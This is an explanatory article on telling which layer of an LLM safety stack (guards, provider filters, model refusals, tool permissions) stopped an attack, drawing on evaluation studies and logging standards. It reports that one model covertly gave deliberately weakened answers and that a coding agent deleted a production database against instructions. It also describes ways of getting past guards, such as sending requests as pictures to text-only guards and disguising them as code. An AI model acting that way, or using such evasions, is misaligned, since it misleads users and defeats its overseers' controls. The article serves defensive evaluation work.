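# Which layer stopped the attack? Attributing blocks in layered LLM safety systems

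## What are the layers, and what counts as stopping an attack?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in answer to a prompt. Most people use one through an application, such as a customer-service chat, a coding assistant, or an agent that reads and sends email. Usually, a provider serves the model over the internet and a builder writes the application around it. Both add safeguards, and the model's training also leads it to decline some requests. A layer is any component of such a system that can stop, change or limit a request, a response or an action. Attribution means identifying which layer was responsible when an attack on the application fails.

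The layered view of LLM safety predates today's agents. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes three nested layers of defense for a chatbot: safety training at the core, then guidance at run time, then filters on inputs and outputs. The run-time guidance is mainly the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Applications that also take actions need another kind of layer, permissions on the actions themselves.

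### Attacks and how evaluators score them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety policy, for instance by wrapping a forbidden question in a story. Prompt injection gets the model or the application to treat attacker-controlled text as an instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates the two terms because an injection need not involve forbidden content. It may leak private data or misuse a tool, for example. If the hostile text is in a web page, email or document that the application fetches, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. Definitions of a jailbreak vary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it as a way of prompting around a model's safeguards, and its safeguards include separate classifiers as well as the model's training.

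The standard score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal against the whole system. To judge success, some evaluators read the outputs themselves, and others have another LLM give a yes-or-no verdict. The crudest method that Dong and colleagues list searches for refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. Judging text alone is not enough for an agent because, as Natanzi and Tang point out, producing unsafe text is not equivalent to sending an unauthorised email.

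### One request, six layers

A user might ask a company's email assistant, which runs on a provider's model, to write and send a message that tricks a clerk at another firm into revealing a password.

A request first passes through the builder's input gate. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) lists refusal-phrase filters, token budgets and rate limits among the defences that builders stack in production. Another common choice is a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. An input gate can read the user's text and whatever the builder knows about the user, but only in formats it accepts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two text-only guards on 100 harmful requests. One guard blocked all 100 when they were typed, and the other blocked 81. Neither guard blocked any when the same words were sent as pictures, because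 the guards never received the pictures. When an input gate blocks a request, the user gets a canned message and the main model never runs.

The provider's input filter comes next and runs separately from the model. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on Azure as a set of classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with optional ones for jailbreaks. A blocked prompt returns an error instead of an answer. The provider knows little about the builder's business, but its filter may check more than what the user typed. The checks on Anthropic's Fable models also cover memory, files, search results and connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

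The provider and the customer can share control of a provider filter. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, Microsoft runs the classifiers, but the customer chooses the severity threshold. An agent's settings also fully override those of the model it uses, so if a customer gives an agent its own settings and forgets to include tool calls, they aren't scanned.

If the prompt passes, the model receives it along with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents the application has fetched. Whoever trained the model is responsible for its refusals, although the builder can make them more or less likely through the system prompt. A model refusal is ordinary text, returned the same way as a normal answer. It can also be partial, as when the model declines to write the phishing message but offers a security-awareness notice.

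The provider's output filter reads the response as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer after the user has read the beginning. An answer in code words may look harmless by itself, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces an "exchange classifier" that reads the response together with the prompt. Human testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's older pair of input and output filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, although the two systems guarded different Claude models. The exchange classifier also checks the prompt before the model answers, so it is both an input and an output filter. In the production version, a lightweight probe of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. That classifier is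 a routed stage, a layer that receives only what an earlier layer sends to it.

The builder can then run an application output check on the finished answer. This check can look for things the provider has no reason to recognise, such as the names of the builder's customers. When it finds one, it typically replaces the answer with a stock message or cuts the offending passage.

The last layer is the action. The agent's software must execute a tool call to send an email, and the builder's tool permission determines whether that call runs. Microsoft publishes an open format for such rules, the Agent Control Specification. In a worked example that fits this case, a rule checks the recipient's address before an email agent calls its send function and denies the call if the recipient is external, and clever wording in the prompt does not change that address. Unlike a stop at any other layer, a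 stop here comes after the model has complied and drafted the email, but the email is not sent. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which the model complied with every attack and the agent software blocked every one.

Real systems are less linear than this walkthrough. An agent may call its model many times for one request, and the Agent Control Specification defines eight points for checks, including one on a tool's output before the model receives it. That check can matter more than the input gate for an indirect prompt injection, because the user's own message is harmless. Layers can also stop working. Azure's filter is fail-open, so a request goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow. Microsoft designed the Agent Control Specification to be fail-closed, so an action does not proceed when a check returns no result.

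### Why builders stack layers

Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, and the usual picture of it is James Reason's Swiss cheese. Each barrier is a slice with holes that open and close at random, and harm gets through only when the holes line up, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains. The arithmetic behind the picture, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, is multiplication: two layers that each miss one attack in ten together miss one in a hundred. That holds only if they fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers facing the same input,

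p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of attacks, more than five times the independent figure. The second layer still helps, as it does whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. There is a further problem with the cheese, which is that Reason's holes line up by chance and an attacker goes looking for them.

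Counting the layers is not trivial either. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, complains that practitioners mistake a doughnut for Swiss cheese, treating one layer with a hole in it as several layers. Safety training may shrink the hole, but a model remains one layer no matter how much training or how many instructions it has had.

### Rules and judgements

A deterministic control applies a fixed rule outside the model, such as barring an agent from writing to a certain database or allowing mail only to addresses on a list (an allowlist). A probabilistic control, such as a guard model, most provider filters or a model refusal, relies on a learned judgement about meaning. A classifier may return the same label each time for the same text, but nobody can guarantee that it will label the next rewording correctly. Natanzi and Tang prefer deterministic controls wherever a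 builder can express the security property outside the model, partly because people can audit them. Many properties are hard to express that way. No allowlist defines manipulative writing, for example, and blocking a send does not prevent the user from pasting the draft into another mail program.

The same rule can be deterministic or probabilistic depending on where the builder puts it. Baracaldo calls a rule in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tests a milder case, an allowlist of web addresses in the system prompt. The allowlist held against four direct attack scenarios on every model tested, but was inconsistent against an indirect one. For attribution, such an allowlist is part of the model layer, because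 it works only when the model follows it.

### Four meanings of "stopped"

Suppose the user asks only for the phishing draft, so no tool is involved. The input gate would block the request, the model would refuse it, and every other layer would let it pass. In the actual run, the gate blocks it. Which layer stopped the attack?

One answer is the stopping layer, the layer that acted first and ended the attack in the actual run. Here that is the gate. Another answer is any layer that would have blocked the attack alone, and both layers meet that test. Under a stricter test, a layer counts only if the attack would have succeeded without it while the rest stayed in place. Neither layer passes, because the model would refuse if the gate were removed, and the gate would block the attack even if the model didn't refuse. A fourth answer is to divide the credit fairly. The two layers are interchangeable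 in this example, so each gets half. The Shapley value, which averages a layer's contribution over every order in which the layers could be added, gives the same split.

| Meaning of "this layer stopped it" | Input gate | Model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acted first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It would have acted alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The attack would have succeeded without it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It holds a fair share of the credit | ½ | ½ | 1 |

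The table counts the same failed attack as one stop, two stops, no stops, or one stop split in half, and none of these counts is wrong. An engineer tracing a user's complaint about a block needs the first row. A builder deciding whether to stop paying for the gate needs the third, but the zeros in that row depend on the other layers. If the model were replaced with one that would write the message, the gate would become indispensable even though the gate itself hadn't changed. The rows also need different evidence. A log of the run can show which layer acted first, but it can't show what the model would have done, because the model never received this request.

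The first and third meanings can give very different counts. In the typed-text test by Zhang and colleagues, the stronger of the two guards blocked all 100 harmful requests, so it acted first 100 times. With no guard, only 3 of the 100 attacks succeeded, because the model behind it refused most of them unaided. The stronger guard's removal loss, the number of extra attacks that succeed when one layer is removed and the rest stay, was therefore 3. The weaker guard blocked 81 requests, and 2 attacks still succeeded, so its removal loss was 1. Counts this small are noisy, but noise can't plausibly explain the difference between 3 and 100.

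### Layers that do something other than block

All four meanings are easiest to apply when a layer either blocks or does nothing, but many layers do something else. Some rewrite text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layer that strips stray characters and corrects typos before the model receives the text. Some only label content. Microsoft's optional filters, when run in "annotate" mode, report flagged content without filtering it. Others limit how fast or how much the system can be used. In Maiorano's tests on synthetic applications, a budget control alone removed every finding of sensitive-information disclosure, because it cut off multi-step attacks before they finished.

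A layer can also change which model answers or weaken the answer. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, Anthropic re-routes it to a less capable model. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user, on an estimated 0.03% of traffic. According to Anthropic's help page, such requests now visibly switch to a different model. Whether a weakened answer counts as a failed attack depends on how the evaluator defines a successful one.

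Labels are the hardest case to attribute, because a label can work through another layer. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* compares three agents, and the model refused at a different rate in hermes than in the other two. The difference came from a label that hermes inserts before it calls the model, stating where a piece of text originated. Adding similar labels to text from tools and memory shifted the results in the same direction. If such a label leads the model to refuse, the model is the layer that stopped the attack, even though the attack would have succeeded without the label.

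## Why does it matter which layer did the stopping?

A builder whose application lets attacks through needs to know which layer to repair. A builder who pays for a guard model needs to know whether it stops any attacks that the main model wouldn't have refused. Anyone who replaces the main model or switches providers may lose the refusals that came from the old model. Researchers who publish a defence can claim credit only for the attacks it stopped, which may be far fewer than the whole system stopped.

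A count of failed attacks can't settle any of these questions, because very different mixes of layers can produce the same count. The clearest measurements of this are in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, where Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of a system's refusals came from its guard. The title gives that share for one guard in three settings, all of which an ordinary results table would describe in the same words.

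### Separating guard blocks from model refusals

A prompt that the guard blocks never reaches the main model, so no prompt can have both a guard block and a model refusal, and the two counts add up without overlap. The guard's share of the refusals is

share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals).

Zhang and colleagues counted a response as a guard block only if it matched the guard's canned message exactly. A looser test, such as similar wording, would have counted some of the model's own refusals as guard blocks. Another LLM then judged which of the remaining responses were refusals. The method works on stored responses, so an evaluator can split the refusals from an old experiment without running it again. But the evaluator has to know the guard's message. An outsider who doesn't know it has to infer the split from the system's behaviour, a problem Hackett and Garraghan (2026)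 study in *Behind the Refusal*.

The main experiment placed WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two small models that accept both text and pictures. Both models have open weights that anyone can download and run, so no provider filter could add refusals. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and the attacks disguised them as either a code-completion exercise or a formal logic problem. Each cell, or combination of guard, model and attack, had 100 prompts.

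On InternVL3 with the code disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 prompts and the model refused 34 of the 72 that got past it. WildGuard therefore accounted for 28 / (28 + 34), or 45%, of the stopped prompts. Its share in the other three cells was 41%, 41% and 44%. In all four, the model stopped more prompts than WildGuard did, although a reader would probably describe the system as protected by WildGuard.

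The evaluators then gave WildGuard the plain request behind the disguise, while the model still received the disguised version. WildGuard blocked 98 prompts and the model refused 1, so WildGuard's share was 98 / (98 + 1), or 99%. When they sent undisguised requests as pictures, WildGuard blocked nothing and its share was 0%. The table gives WildGuard's results per 100 prompts, using only the code disguise for the middle and last settings.

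| What WildGuard received | Model | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share | Attack success without guard | Attack success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in a picture | InternVL3 | 0 | 91 | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| Placeholder text, with the request in a picture | Pixtral | 0 | 36 | 0% | 60% | 59% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | InternVL3 | 28 | 34 | 45% | 57% | 48% |
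| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | Pixtral | 28 | 35 | 44% | 60% | 44% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | InternVL3 | 98 | 1 | 99% | 57% | 1% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | Pixtral | 98 | 1 | 99% | 60% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues thought of this calculation after they had collected the data, so the pattern they found might have been peculiar to those runs. To check, they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 held-out cells, and both were correct. They also collected the disguised-request data a second time. The guard again blocked 28 to 30 prompts per cell when it received the attack as sent, against 33 to 45 model refusals, and again blocked 98 given the plain request.

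### A guard that never receives the request

An attacker can put a running system in the 0% setting. Two text-only guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, blocked most typed requests and no pictures. That result alone could also mean the guards are bad at recognising harmful pictures.

A control with harmless inputs rules that out. The evaluators made pictures of 100 ordinary harmless requests and of 100 harmless requests that an earlier benchmark had selected because they look suspicious. Neither guard blocked any of these, or any of the 100 pictures of harmful requests. Both guards did distinguish between the two harmless sets when the requests were typed. WildGuard blocked 13 of the ordinary requests and 78 of the suspicious-looking ones, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 and 10. Since the pictures never reach these guards, retraining them on more harmful requests would not help.

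Two systems can have similar refusal totals even when their guards contribute very different amounts. With the requests in pictures and InternVL3 as the model, the judge classed 100 of 100 responses as refusals in the system whose guard accepts images (GuardReasoner-VL), and 91 of 100 in the system with a text-only guard. The image-reading guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its system, while the text-only guard produced none of the 91.

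### A guard that receives more than the attacker sent

The 99% setting can't happen in deployment. A test record for a disguised attack holds both the original request and the disguised version that the attacker sends, so the evaluator has to choose which one to feed to the defence's internal steps. A deployed guard gets only the disguised version, and if it could recover the original, the disguise would already have failed.

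The text given to the guard greatly affects how useful it appears. On InternVL3 with the code disguise, WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 points when it received what the attacker sent and by 56 points when it received the plain request. Across the four cells, the real reductions were 9 to 20 points, but giving the guard the plain request inflated them to between 38 and 59.

The most extreme case is ECSO, a more elaborate defence. When a prompt includes an image, ECSO has the model answer and then check whether its answer was harmful. If the check flags the answer, ECSO has the model describe the image and answer again from the description, without the image. ECSO does nothing when there is no image, so Zhang and colleagues gave disguised text attacks an irrelevant image, a typed sentence about a mountain landscape, to trigger the extra steps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the code disguise,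 the extra steps cut attack success by 63 points, from 68% to 5%, when they received the plain request. When they received the disguised request, as they would in deployment, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

The exact figure of 3 is uncertain because the two versions ran on different days. When the evaluators repeated both in one session, the deployable benefit on that cell was 11 points, still not significant. The inflation appeared again on all four cells they repeated, at 23 to 49 points. But it did not appear with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the logic disguise, where ECSO's benefit was 24 points with the plain text and 27 without it.

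The inflation in ECSO's results came from the step that writes the new answer, although the evaluators had predicted that the plain text would help the harm check notice the attack. They tested this by supplying the plain text to one step at a time. Supplying it to the answer-writing step lowered attack success by 18 points on InternVL3 and 26 on Pixtral, both with the code disguise, while supplying it to the harm check alone made no significant difference. In the answer-writing step, the model was answering a plainly worded harmful request that the attacker had never sent, so the evaluation had in effect replaced the attack with one that was easier to stop. The plain text made almost no difference to SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and votes among the answers, where it reached only the vote among finished answers. SemanticSmooth cut attack success on InternVL3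 with the code disguise from 57% to 2% or 3%, with or without the plain text.

Even a careful evaluator can make this mistake, because ECSO's reference code builds every step from a single prompt field, and a faithful copy of it supplies the plain text automatically. Zhang and colleagues also read the code of four other test frameworks and of a widely used benchmark, which stores the two texts side by side without marking which is which. They found no published number inflated by this mistake. The only confirmed case is the gap in their own measurements, so the evidence supports a warning about how people build these tests, but no stronger claim about the existing literature.

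### Refusals are not the same as prevented harm

The share divides a system's refusals among its layers, but a refusal doesn't always prevent a successful attack. On InternVL3 with the code disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 prompts, but its removal loss was only 9, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Most of the prompts it blocked would apparently have failed anyway.

The count can also overstate the model's share. Of the 34 responses in that cell that the judge classed as model refusals, 13 also contained harmful content, because the model declined and then partly complied. Leaving those 13 out would raise the guard's share from 45% to 57%. The block counts are exact, but the refusal counts depend on what the judge accepts as a refusal. The refusal counts also vary in ways that are hard to explain. InternVL3 refused 75 of the 100 picture requests with no guard and 91 with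 a text-only guard, even though that guard blocked none of them and changed nothing.

A share of 0% doesn't mean that a system is unsafe either. WildGuard contributed nothing against the picture attacks on InternVL3, but only 7% of them succeeded because the model refused nearly all of them. The low success rate therefore can't be credited to WildGuard.

A low attack success rate doesn't show that a defence works, because a system can achieve one by refusing everything. The SAGE defence wraps each request in instructions to check it for harm. When an irrelevant image was attached, at most 1 in 100 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite under SAGE, but the model also refused all 100 harmless requests. Attack success rates should therefore be reported alongside the refusal rate for harmless requests.

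The method also works only for a layer that replaces the model's response with a known message, so it can't divide credit between the model and a defence like ECSO, which rewrites the conversation and never blocks. The detailed comparisons use two small models and two disguises, and nobody adapted the attacks to the defences. The percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for other systems, but the finding that they can move from 0% to 99% with no change to the guard probably will.

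### Which layer to repair

The problem in the picture test is easy to fix. The builder needs either a guard that accepts images or a step that turns images into text. GuardReasoner-VL reduced the attack success rate on Pixtral's picture requests from 60% to 2%.

Disguised text is a harder case because the guard does receive it. Either the guard's network never recovers the meaning, or it recovers the meaning and the guard still returns "safe". Better training on verdicts might help in the second case, but in the first there is no recovered meaning to base a verdict on, so the builder needs something like a decoding step. The builder can't tell from a single success rate which remedy to fund.

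Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell these apart in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognise harmful requests in plain text, then applied it while the same guards processed 100 harmful requests under 19 encodings. If the probe detected harm and the guard still returned "safe", the harmful content was present in the guard's activations but the guard hadn't acted on it.

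For text with invisible characters inserted between the visible ones, only 8 prompts in 100 for one guard and 7 for the other fell into this category, down from 17 and 23 before the researchers excluded prompts the probe had been trained on. An ordinary significance test would have let them report results for 17 of the 19 encodings on one guard and 12 on the other. Controlling for prompt length, which the probe could exploit, reduced those numbers to 6 and 7, and further checks removed more. The researchers could get no reading for real ciphers. Even where the probe works, it shows only that the information is present in the network, and the guard may have no way of using it to reach a verdict. A builder can therefore find out with little effort whether a request reached the guard, but finding out why the guard passed a request it received is still mostly a research project.

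*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* treats the model's compliance and the software's execution of an action as independent events, so an agent has one more place to check for what stopped an attack.

### Whether to pay for a layer or remove it

Repairs can cause more harmless requests to be refused, and how many more depends on the guard. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a step that transcribes images so that text-only guards could screen them. For Llama Guard 3, this raised the share of picture attacks blocked by 70 points and the share of harmless requests blocked by 9. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 points and 69 points. A builder who compared the guards only on attacks would pick WildGuard, despite its much larger increase in harmless requests blocked. The harmless requests in the test were chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would have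 a smaller share of their requests blocked.

The same study separated the guard's refusals of harmless requests from the model's. With no guard, Qwen2.5-VL refused 25.8% of them and InternVL3 refused 59.8%. Under the full recovery step, which also decodes disguised text, the totals on InternVL3 ranged from 63% to 84% across five guards. The guards caused every increase, and they blocked more harmless requests than the increase alone, because the model would have refused some of those anyway. If a builder removed the guard in response to complaints, InternVL3 would still refuse 59.8% of harmless requests. Those refusals make up most of the total, and only a different model or different instructions to the model could fix them.

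A repair can also work as designed and still leave the system about as vulnerable as before. When Zhang and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of eleven encoding attacks succeeded, the best single guard on Qwen2.5-VL let 66% of requests through, and the best combination of guard and recovery step let through 68%. The recovery step had blocked the picture channel, but other attacks, such as the code disguise, still got through. Most evaluations report the average over attacks, which in this study understated the attacker's success rate about fourfold.

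A vendor that reports a block rate therefore needs to say which attack produced it. Alotaibi and Ahmed report a filter that, at a single threshold, blocked every prompt carrying a particular adversarial suffix (a string added to the end of a request to defeat safety training) but none of 100 fluently written attacks. The filter would help a builder whose attackers use that suffix, but not one who faces the fluent attacks.

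### What happens when the model changes

The picture test shows how much safety can depend on the model behind the guard. Suppose a builder runs WildGuard in front of InternVL3 and then switches to Pixtral. WildGuard blocks all 100 typed requests with either model. It blocks none of the requests in pictures with either model, and attack success on those rises from 7% to 59% after the switch. A dashboard of guard blocks would show no change. A builder who had recorded that InternVL3 was responsible for all 91 refusals of picture requests would know to test Pixtral before switching.

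Builders don't always choose when to change models, because providers retire them on their own schedule. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied code changes on GitHub that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Only 8% of those that named a new model went to a different provider. Just 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (tests that check whether old behaviour still holds). Some developers surely test without saying so, and the study did not look at safety specifically, but many applications probably get a new model layer without anyone measuring what it refuses.

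A newer model from the same company may well refuse less often. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their successors, on the same 726 adversarial prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused outright substantially less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had, while Alibaba's newer Qwen model refused more often than its predecessor. Fewer outright refusals don't necessarily mean more harm, since a model can also respond safely by answering part of a request or redirecting the user. But a builder who relied on those refusals would have lost some of them. The tests went through the companies' interfaces, so they couldn't show whether the models themselves had changed or the providers had altered their filters.

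### What a defence's authors may claim

Results from testing a model by itself apply only to the model, not to a deployed system that adds filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier jailbreak studies overestimated the practical danger because they left out the filters that deployed systems usually have. They tested ten attacks on 417 harmful prompts and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. One attack succeeded 99% of the time against Mistral-7B without a filter, but OpenAI's moderation filter flagged all of that attack's prompts.

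A result for "at least one filter" may overstate the protection a builder gets, because a builder doesn't run every filter. The same OpenAI filter missed 64% of attempts on the same model when the attack hid the request in code. Even when a system with a filter stops most attacks, that result on its own doesn't show that the filter stops them, because the model may have refused the same prompts, as InternVL3 did behind the text-only guards.

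To make a claim about the filter itself, authors need to report its blocks separately from the model's refusals, give attack success with and without the filter, and state what text the filter received. Sixteen of the defences surveyed in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) measure contributions by removing or isolating stages, although removal can also mislead. For WildGuard on InternVL3 with the code disguise, a paper that did all three would report 28 blocks and a 9-point fall in attack success that might be noise. A paper that gave only the system's total would report 62 refusals, and one that fed WildGuard the plain request would report a 56-point fall.

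## What must a system record to show which layer acted?

A system should log an entry for every layer on every request, because a single line per request marked "allowed" or "blocked" can't show which layer acted. Each entry should give the request's identifier, the layer's name and version, what the layer received, its score and threshold if it has them, its verdict, what happened next, and the time. The system should record the final outcome for the request as a whole, since an attack can pass several layers and still fail.

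Suppose the input gate misses the earlier phishing request to the email assistant, the provider's input filter doesn't answer in time, and the model refuses. The record could look like this, with invented values.

Request 4182, received at 10:14:07. Final outcome: no email sent, user shown a refusal. Stopping layer: model.

| Layer and version | What it received | Score (threshold) | Verdict | What happened | Seconds elapsed |
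|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate, guard model 2.1 | The user's typed message | 0.41 (0.50) | Safe | Passed | 0.1 |
| Provider input filter, version unknown | The full prompt | None returned | None | Timed out, request allowed | 1.1 |
| Model, September release | The full prompt | None | Refusal, according to judge 3 | Refused | 2.9 |
| Provider output filter, version unknown | The refusal | None returned | Safe | Passed | 3.0 |
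| Application output check, rule set 14 | The refusal | None | No match | Passed | 3.0 |
| Tool permission, policy 7 | Nothing | None | None | Never reached | – |

The two output checks passed a refusal, so their entries are no evidence of how they would have treated a phishing message. The builder can fill in the provider's rows only with the decisions the provider reports.

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

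In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited each decision made by their own system, CASCADE. CASCADE filters text for applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They ran it on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious. Without its optional LLM reviewer, CASCADE blocked 51, referred 3,424 to a person and allowed the rest.

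The log recorded a reason for every decision, so the auditors could trace all 51 blocks. In 24 cases, the score exceeded the block threshold. All 24 were among the first 48 requests, while the component that supplies the thresholds was still warming up. Twelve of those texts appeared again later in the run, and CASCADE referred them to a person instead of blocking them. The other 27 blocks came from an output guard, which is meant to check responses. The test had no responses, so the software gave the guard the first 100 characters of the input. Of those 27 texts, 23 were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password, and they were the only harmless texts CASCADE blocked. A log field for each layer's input would have made it obvious that the guard was checking the wrong text.

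The scores were less useful because CASCADE decides on a combined score, but the log held only the score from one stage. The code and its settings contained four possible review thresholds. The auditors inferred from two clusters in the logged scores that 0.36 was the one in force, but they could not recover the block threshold that applied after the warm-up. The version field matters too. An earlier version of the auditors' paper treated the rule engine they had tested by itself and the rule module inside the full system as the same component. The two have the same interface, but the engine flagged 2,216 texts and the module flagged 3,707.

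### Values to keep separate

CASCADE has three possible outcomes, but most evaluations allow only two. Its false-positive rate is 11.70% if referrals to a person count as detections and 1.51% if only blocks do. Turning on the LLM reviewer converted 1,492 referrals into blocks, but no score changed when both counted as detections.

The record should have separate values for blocked, refused, rewritten, rate-limited, timed out, errored and never reached. "Blocked" is for a filter or gate, and "refused" is for the model. After a rewrite, later layers check a different text from the one the user sent. A rate limit may be unrelated to the request's content. A timeout or an error means that the layer gave no verdict, whether or not the request then went through. If a log records a fail-open timeout as a pass, the filter appears to have approved the request.

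Builders are most likely to overlook "never reached", because a layer that didn't run leaves no record. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) gives the example of AttriGuard, a defence that compares an agent's proposed tool calls with reference calls. An exact match goes through automatically, and other calls can go to a closer review. In 240 trials of each kind, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be noise, but a working defence should block unauthorised calls more often. The review did so among the calls that reached it, but more of the unauthorised calls had matched their reference exactly and skipped it. Logging those calls as "passed" would make it look as if the review had allowed them.

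### Current tracing standards

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a request into spans, which are timed records of single operations, so a span is well suited to holding a layer's entry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event for the result of an evaluation, with a name, score, label, explanation and error type, but no event for a guardrail's decision. A builder could store a guard's verdict in the evaluation event, but that event has no field for the threshold or for what the system did with the verdict. It also describes evaluations of a model's output, so it is a poor fit for a block before the model runs.

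The OpenTelemetry GenAI standard is still changing. The current conventions are in a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. That repository had no official release as of August 21, 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

In the meantime, some software defines its own guardrail spans. Microsoft's OpenTelemetry package has one that records the guard's target, decision and reason, along with any findings and their risk scores. One operation can have several of these spans if the builder chains guards. OpenInference's *semantic conventions*, another tracing specification, also include a guardrail span type.

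NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library, comes closest to recording the stopping layer directly. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, the library records every check that runs as a span, and a field called rail.stop marks a check that stopped the request. In the newer of the library's two engines, a passing check leaves that field empty and a check that never ran has no span, so a lost span looks the same as a layer that the request never reached. When a request is blocked, the output stored for the whole request is the refusal message the user received, not what the model wrote. The traces omit prompts and responses by default because they can contain sensitive data. A builder with the same concern could store a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, along with the text's format, which would be enough to show whether two layers received the same thing.

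### A tutor with four layers

Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, tested a programming tutor whose attackers are students trying to get complete solutions. Its four layers run out of numerical order. Layer 1 compares the query with 30 text patterns typical of attacks. Layer 3 wraps the student's text in markers and blocks attempts to break out of them. The model then answers, and Layer 2 checks that the answer has the expected structure and contains no web scripts. Layer 4 monitors the whole session and steps in after repeated blocks or very rapid queries. The algorithm returns each block with the number of the layer that made it.

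The test used 480 synthetic queries in English and Brazilian Portuguese, of which 369 were attacks and 111 were ordinary student questions. The system blocked 198 attacks and none of the ordinary questions. Layer 1 made 112 of the blocks, which leaves 86 for Layers 2 and 3. Layer 4 blocked none, because it reacts only to repeated behaviour and every query was a single turn. Someone who had only the block counts might well remove Layer 4 without knowing that the test could not trigger it.

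Maiorano then sent the 171 escaped attacks to GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure service, with a system prompt for tutoring. The provider's filter rejected 71 of them, and the model refused or redirected the other 100. Together, the two runs show which layer stopped each attack.

| Stopping layer | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Layer 1, text patterns | 112 |
| Layers 2 and 3, structure and markers | 86 |
| Layer 4, session behaviour | 0 |
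| Provider filter | 71 |
| Model | 100 |
| None | 0 |

The paper's headline bypass rate of 46% is the share of attacks that got past the tutor's own layers. The attack success rate of the whole system was zero, according to a pattern-based check that could have missed subtle leaks. The paper also gives a bypass rate of 100% for a system with no defence and describes this as every attack succeeding. That is doubtful, because the provider and the model stopped all 171 attacks that reached them. Nobody sent them the 198 attacks that the tutor's layers blocked, so the removal loss of those layers is unknown and could be zero.

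Layer 2's role in the main run is also in some doubt, because it probably had no real answers to check. The run averaged 2.5 milliseconds per query, which is too fast for a call to a large model, and Maiorano describes adding the tutor model only for the later run. The published counts aren't enough to settle this, but a field recording what the layer received would be.

Other recorded details were more informative. Each query had a language tag, which showed that 25% of English attacks and 73% of Portuguese attacks got past the tutor's layers. Maiorano also kept the scores from Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier, so its results could be calculated at eleven thresholds without running it again. At the default threshold of about 0.03, Prompt Guard let 38.5% of attacks through and blocked 3.6% of ordinary questions. At 0.05, it let 40.7% of attacks through and blocked no ordinary questions.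 At that threshold it blocks a larger share of attacks than the tutor's own layers, but it takes about 30 times as long per query.

### Stopping at the first block or running every layer

Maiorano's algorithm stops as soon as one layer blocks. This saves time, because Layer 1 takes about 0.03 milliseconds and the slower layers never process what it catches. But the log doesn't show what those layers would have done with the 112 attacks that Layer 1 blocked.

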